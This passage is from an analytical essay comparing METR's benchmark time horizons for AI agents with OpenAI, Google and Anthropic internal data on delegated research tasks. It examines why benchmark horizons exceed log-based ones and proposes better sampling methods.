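| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These four numbers give a rough curve of success rate against task length, if every task in a band is treated as having the band's middle length on a log scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. But the slope falls from 0.69 to 0.46, so the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are shaky because they extend the curve far below two hours. For example, with the same October success rate for the shorter band but a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes.

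In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the success rates in the table, because an agent can finish some multi-day tasks with direction and still fail most half-day tasks without help.

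The kind of work matters as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. At a slope of 0.6, a task would have to be 16 times as long for its success rate to fall that far. Some of the difference may come from length, because each rate combines tasks of all lengths.

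Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, describes the 25% as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% includes any task an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

OpenAI warned that it had updated its method for the comparison between March and October, and that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. A change in the mix of tasks could raise the success rate considerably. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from one fifth to two fifths of its work and serving code makes up the rest, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%, although it is no better at either task.

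There is some evidence of such a shift. For the September report, OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of AI research activities, modelled on O*NET, to classify the text its agents produced. In January, most of the text was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in monitoring runs and technical help. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction, so the success rates hardly cover the decisions that depend most on judgement. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

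### What Google and Anthropic measured

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

That leaves about 12% of changes that agents made alone, far below OpenAI's 46%, but the two figures are not comparable. Google's percentage counts every code change equally, whether it takes five minutes or five days. People may also steer changes that an agent could have finished without them. Naam's comparison, discussed below, includes a length-based figure for Google of about nine minutes at 80% success.

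Anthropic measured how much of its own AI research and development work its model Claude led. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time.

Unlike OpenAI's rate, Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, including what people kept for themselves, so Anthropic's staff can't raise it just by delegating only easy tasks. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work, measured in hours, and agents finished 46% of that half unaided, the agents would be finishing 23% of the total. The closeness of that figure to Anthropic's means little because Anthropic counts supervised work and OpenAI's rate excludes it. Anthropic's index also relies partly on ratings by Claude itself.

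### How Naam arrives at a factor of 33

METR has not measured a horizon for every recent model, so Naam estimated the missing ones from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. The estimates are based on how ECI scores relate to METR horizons in models that have both. To compare benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's internal data, Naam then divided the estimated horizon by the length of task at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time.

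He did this in several ways. One version matches the models on both sides, another uses the best model available on September 1, and a third uses the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress:

| Benchmark or forecast figure | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate, matched models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
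| ECI estimate, best model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The ECI estimate for the best model is 26.7 hours. Dividing this by 133 and 177 gives 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the matched comparison uses the same internal figures, its benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours, so the choice of model on the benchmark side changes the result by a factor of about four.

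OpenAI's published success rates support Naam's internal figure, because the rough curve above gave an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The gap is smaller at 50% success. At a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, which is 15 times the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's October data.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This comparison depends even more on the choice of success rate. On the rough curve, OpenAI's 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double, but its 50% horizon doubled in five months, which is not far from the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest trend.

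Naam attributes the gap to evaluators' need for tasks that a program can score. He says METR understands this problem and is working on it.

### Objections to the comparison

An addendum to Naam's essay discusses three objections: ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible.

The ECI objection is reasonable, because an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success is well beyond the range where METR trusted its measurements in May. METR's November update allows a rough check. If the working week Faisal reported is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon at a slope of 0.6 is about eight hours. That is less than a third of the ECI estimate for the best model, but still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Replacing ECI would therefore reduce the largest ratios in the table but barely change the smallest.

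If Anthropic were far ahead, the best benchmark results would come from a company that is missing from the internal data. Matching the models should remove most of this effect, and a factor of 33 remains after matching. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released anything as detailed as OpenAI's figures, which he considers irresponsible. He also criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

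Impossible tasks are a more serious problem, especially at 80% success. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to repair a run whose data no longer exist. If 15% of requests at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 on possible tasks, this would cut the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to about 10, but the 50% horizon only to 2 hours 40 minutes. If 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

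Nobody has published the share of impossible requests in these logs. It could be large, since even prepared and checked benchmark tasks are often faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. If 30% of researchers' requests were impossible too, agents would have succeeded at exactly half of the possible four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. That would put the 50% horizon at about 5.7 hours and shrink the gap at 50% from a factor of 15 to about 6.

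METR and OpenAI also define success differently. Nobody interrupts an agent during a METR task. In OpenAI's November figures, the agent has to complete the task without intervention, so a task it would probably have completed may not count as a success if the researcher changes the plan halfway through. Researchers may also apply stricter standards than a scoring program, like the maintainers whose standards cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon to about a sixth.

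OpenAI's time estimates, unlike METR's, may assume a researcher who already knows the code. METR's contractors needed about 80 extra minutes. Adding that to OpenAI's 12 minutes gives about 92, which would reduce the factor of 33 to about 4.

### How much of the gap comes from the tasks

Some of these explanations describe ways a suite fails to represent real work. Researchers' tasks depend on knowledge of the project, and someone has to be satisfied with the result. Impossible requests are also an ordinary part of work, although an evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do has good reason to exclude them. Errors in the ECI conversion, however, are unrelated to how METR chose its tasks.

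The comparison doesn't show how much each cause contributes. If the corrections for impossible tasks, project knowledge and stricter standards were each as large as in the examples above, applying all three to the 50% horizons would close the whole gap. That is optimistic, because the corrections probably overlap and the evidence on stricter standards comes from older models. Still, the factor of 33 does not mean that METR's tasks are 33 times too easy.

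Suite horizons are longer than the ones from the companies' logs in every version of Naam's calculation. The direction of this gap is more informative than its size, because a preference for hard tasks would make suite horizons too short, while a preference for clean tasks would make them too long. If task selection explains a substantial part of the gap, the preference for clean tasks has affected the level of METR's horizons more than the preference for hard ones. The gap is weak evidence about METR's trend, because the logs cover only a few months and OpenAI changed its method during that time.

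Whatever the causes, an employer should not use METR's horizons directly to predict how often agents will finish ordinary research tasks alone.

### Delegated work is a selected sample too

OpenAI's logs contain only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. A researcher who has watched an agent fail three times at writing serving code may write the next piece alone, and the logs will omit that task. If people mostly keep for themselves the tasks that agents would fail, the success rate on all research tasks is lower than the rate in the logs, and the gap between benchmark suites and real work is even larger than Naam found.

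But people don't need to expect success to try an agent. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, while writing the request and checking the result takes 15 minutes. Leaving aside the cost of computing, delegating saves time on average if the agent has more than about an 8% chance of success. This is one reason people can use agents heavily even when the success rate is 35%.

OpenAI's researchers seem to be delegating more freely. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and $2,400 worth in October. By then, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. When attempts are easy to start, researchers can hand over tasks that are unlikely to succeed and problems they are already stuck on. OpenAI reports that attendance has declined at the office hours where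 several teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Agents may now be getting some of the awkward problems that colleagues used to solve, which would lower the agents' success rate.

Researchers also split long jobs. If someone divides an eight-hour job into four two-hour pieces, an agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 succeeds at 65% of the pieces, compared with 35% of whole eight-hour jobs. The log would contain four two-hour tasks and no eight-hour task. The success rate leaves out the researcher's work in dividing the job, dealing with the one or two pieces that fail, and combining the results. The tasks left in the longest band are those that people either couldn't split or trusted the agent to handle whole.

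The success rate in the logs can fall while agents improve. For example, coding and planning might each make up half of a team's two-hour tasks. An old model succeeds at 70% of the coding and 30% of the planning, so the team delegates only the coding, and the logged success rate is 70%. A new model succeeds at 80% of the coding and 50% of the planning, so the team delegates everything, and the logged rate falls to 65%. Yet the new model is better at both kinds of work, and the success rate across all the team's tasks, delegated or not, has risen from 50% to 65%. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, so its figures may understate progress. Better judgement about what to delegate would have the opposite effect, raising the logged rate even if the agents hadn't improved.

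### Longer requests do not show longer horizons

Data on the length of requests are easier to find than data on success. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside and outside the company. By May 2026, 80.6% of the individual users in their sample had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. The latter share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

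The share of users who have ever made a long request depends heavily on how often people use the tool. Suppose 0.3% of requests are for more than eight hours of human work. About 3% of people who make ten requests will have made one that long, compared with about 26% of people who make 100. The share can therefore grow almost ninefold without requests getting longer. Requests probably have become longer as well, but this share doesn't show by how much.

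The times are also uncertain. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that a model estimated them from a 0.1% random sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries. OpenAI treats the thresholds as directional rather than exact, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Johnston and colleagues' request lengths also describe only what people attempted, so they don't show how many requests for eight hours of work succeeded.

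Human time is also hard to estimate for work that agents have already done. Epoch AI used language models to judge the human effort behind contributions to Codex's own code. It warns that such estimates give only an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. An agent might write 2,000 lines to solve a problem that an engineer would have solved in 100. An estimate based on the finished code would then put the task in a much longer time band than one based on the original request.

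### Which occupations' tasks people build agents for

Company logs cover only a few kinds of job. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for delegation across the whole economy by studying skills, which are files of instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. They consider a skill better evidence of delegation than a chatbot conversation, because a skill takes some effort to write, while a conversation may be only an experiment. They also point out that a single conversation can cover several tasks or only part of one.

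The researchers started with 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub repositories. They removed duplicates, files they couldn't retrieve, skills with very short or non-English descriptions, and skills unrelated to work, which left about 888,000. A language model converted each skill's description and each of 17,951 O*NET task statements into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers compared these lists to measure how closely the skills matched each task statement. They then averaged the results for each of 748 occupations, giving more weight to tasks that workers rate as important.

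Their index agrees more closely with measures of what AI is technically able to do than with measures of how people use chatbots. The researchers attribute this to people putting effort into building a skill only where the technology can do the work reliably, whereas trying something in a chatbot takes almost no effort. Such selection would make delegated work easier for agents than other work.

Ability doesn't explain everything, though. The index rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid professionals may have tasks that are hard to specify in advance, or more freedom to decide how quickly to turn their work into routines. The first possibility resembles the bias in benchmarks, because tasks that are hard to specify are hard to delegate and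 to test. If the second is right, delegation data omit some work that agents could do, for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

The index is a limited guide to real work. Its contributors are mostly technically skilled early adopters who share skills that other people might find useful. If a programmer publishes a skill for reviewing contracts, the index counts it towards legal work even if no lawyer ever uses it. The index also contains no success rates or working hours, so it shows which occupational tasks people have tried to turn into routines for agents, but not how much of an occupation's work they have handed over.

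### Using the logs as a sampling frame

Company logs could still serve as the sampling frame that horizon suites lack. OpenAI could randomly sample requests from each length band and restore the code to its state at the time of each request. Agents would attempt the tasks without help, and two groups of engineers, one new to the project and one familiar with it, would do the same tasks under timed conditions. The researchers who made the requests would judge the results without knowing whether an agent or a person produced them. The difference between the two groups' times would show how much of Naam's gap comes from project knowledge, and the tasks that neither group could finish would give a rough estimate of the share that is impossible.

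The logs don't include tasks that researchers keep for themselves, so studying those tasks requires a different method. OpenAI could message randomly chosen researchers at random times and ask what they were working on, how long they expected it to take, and whether they had considered giving it to an agent. Tasks would appear in this sample in proportion to the hours they take, so it would represent working time rather than the number of tasks. Running agents on even a few dozen of the tasks that researchers had kept would show whether they hold back mainly the work that agents can't do.
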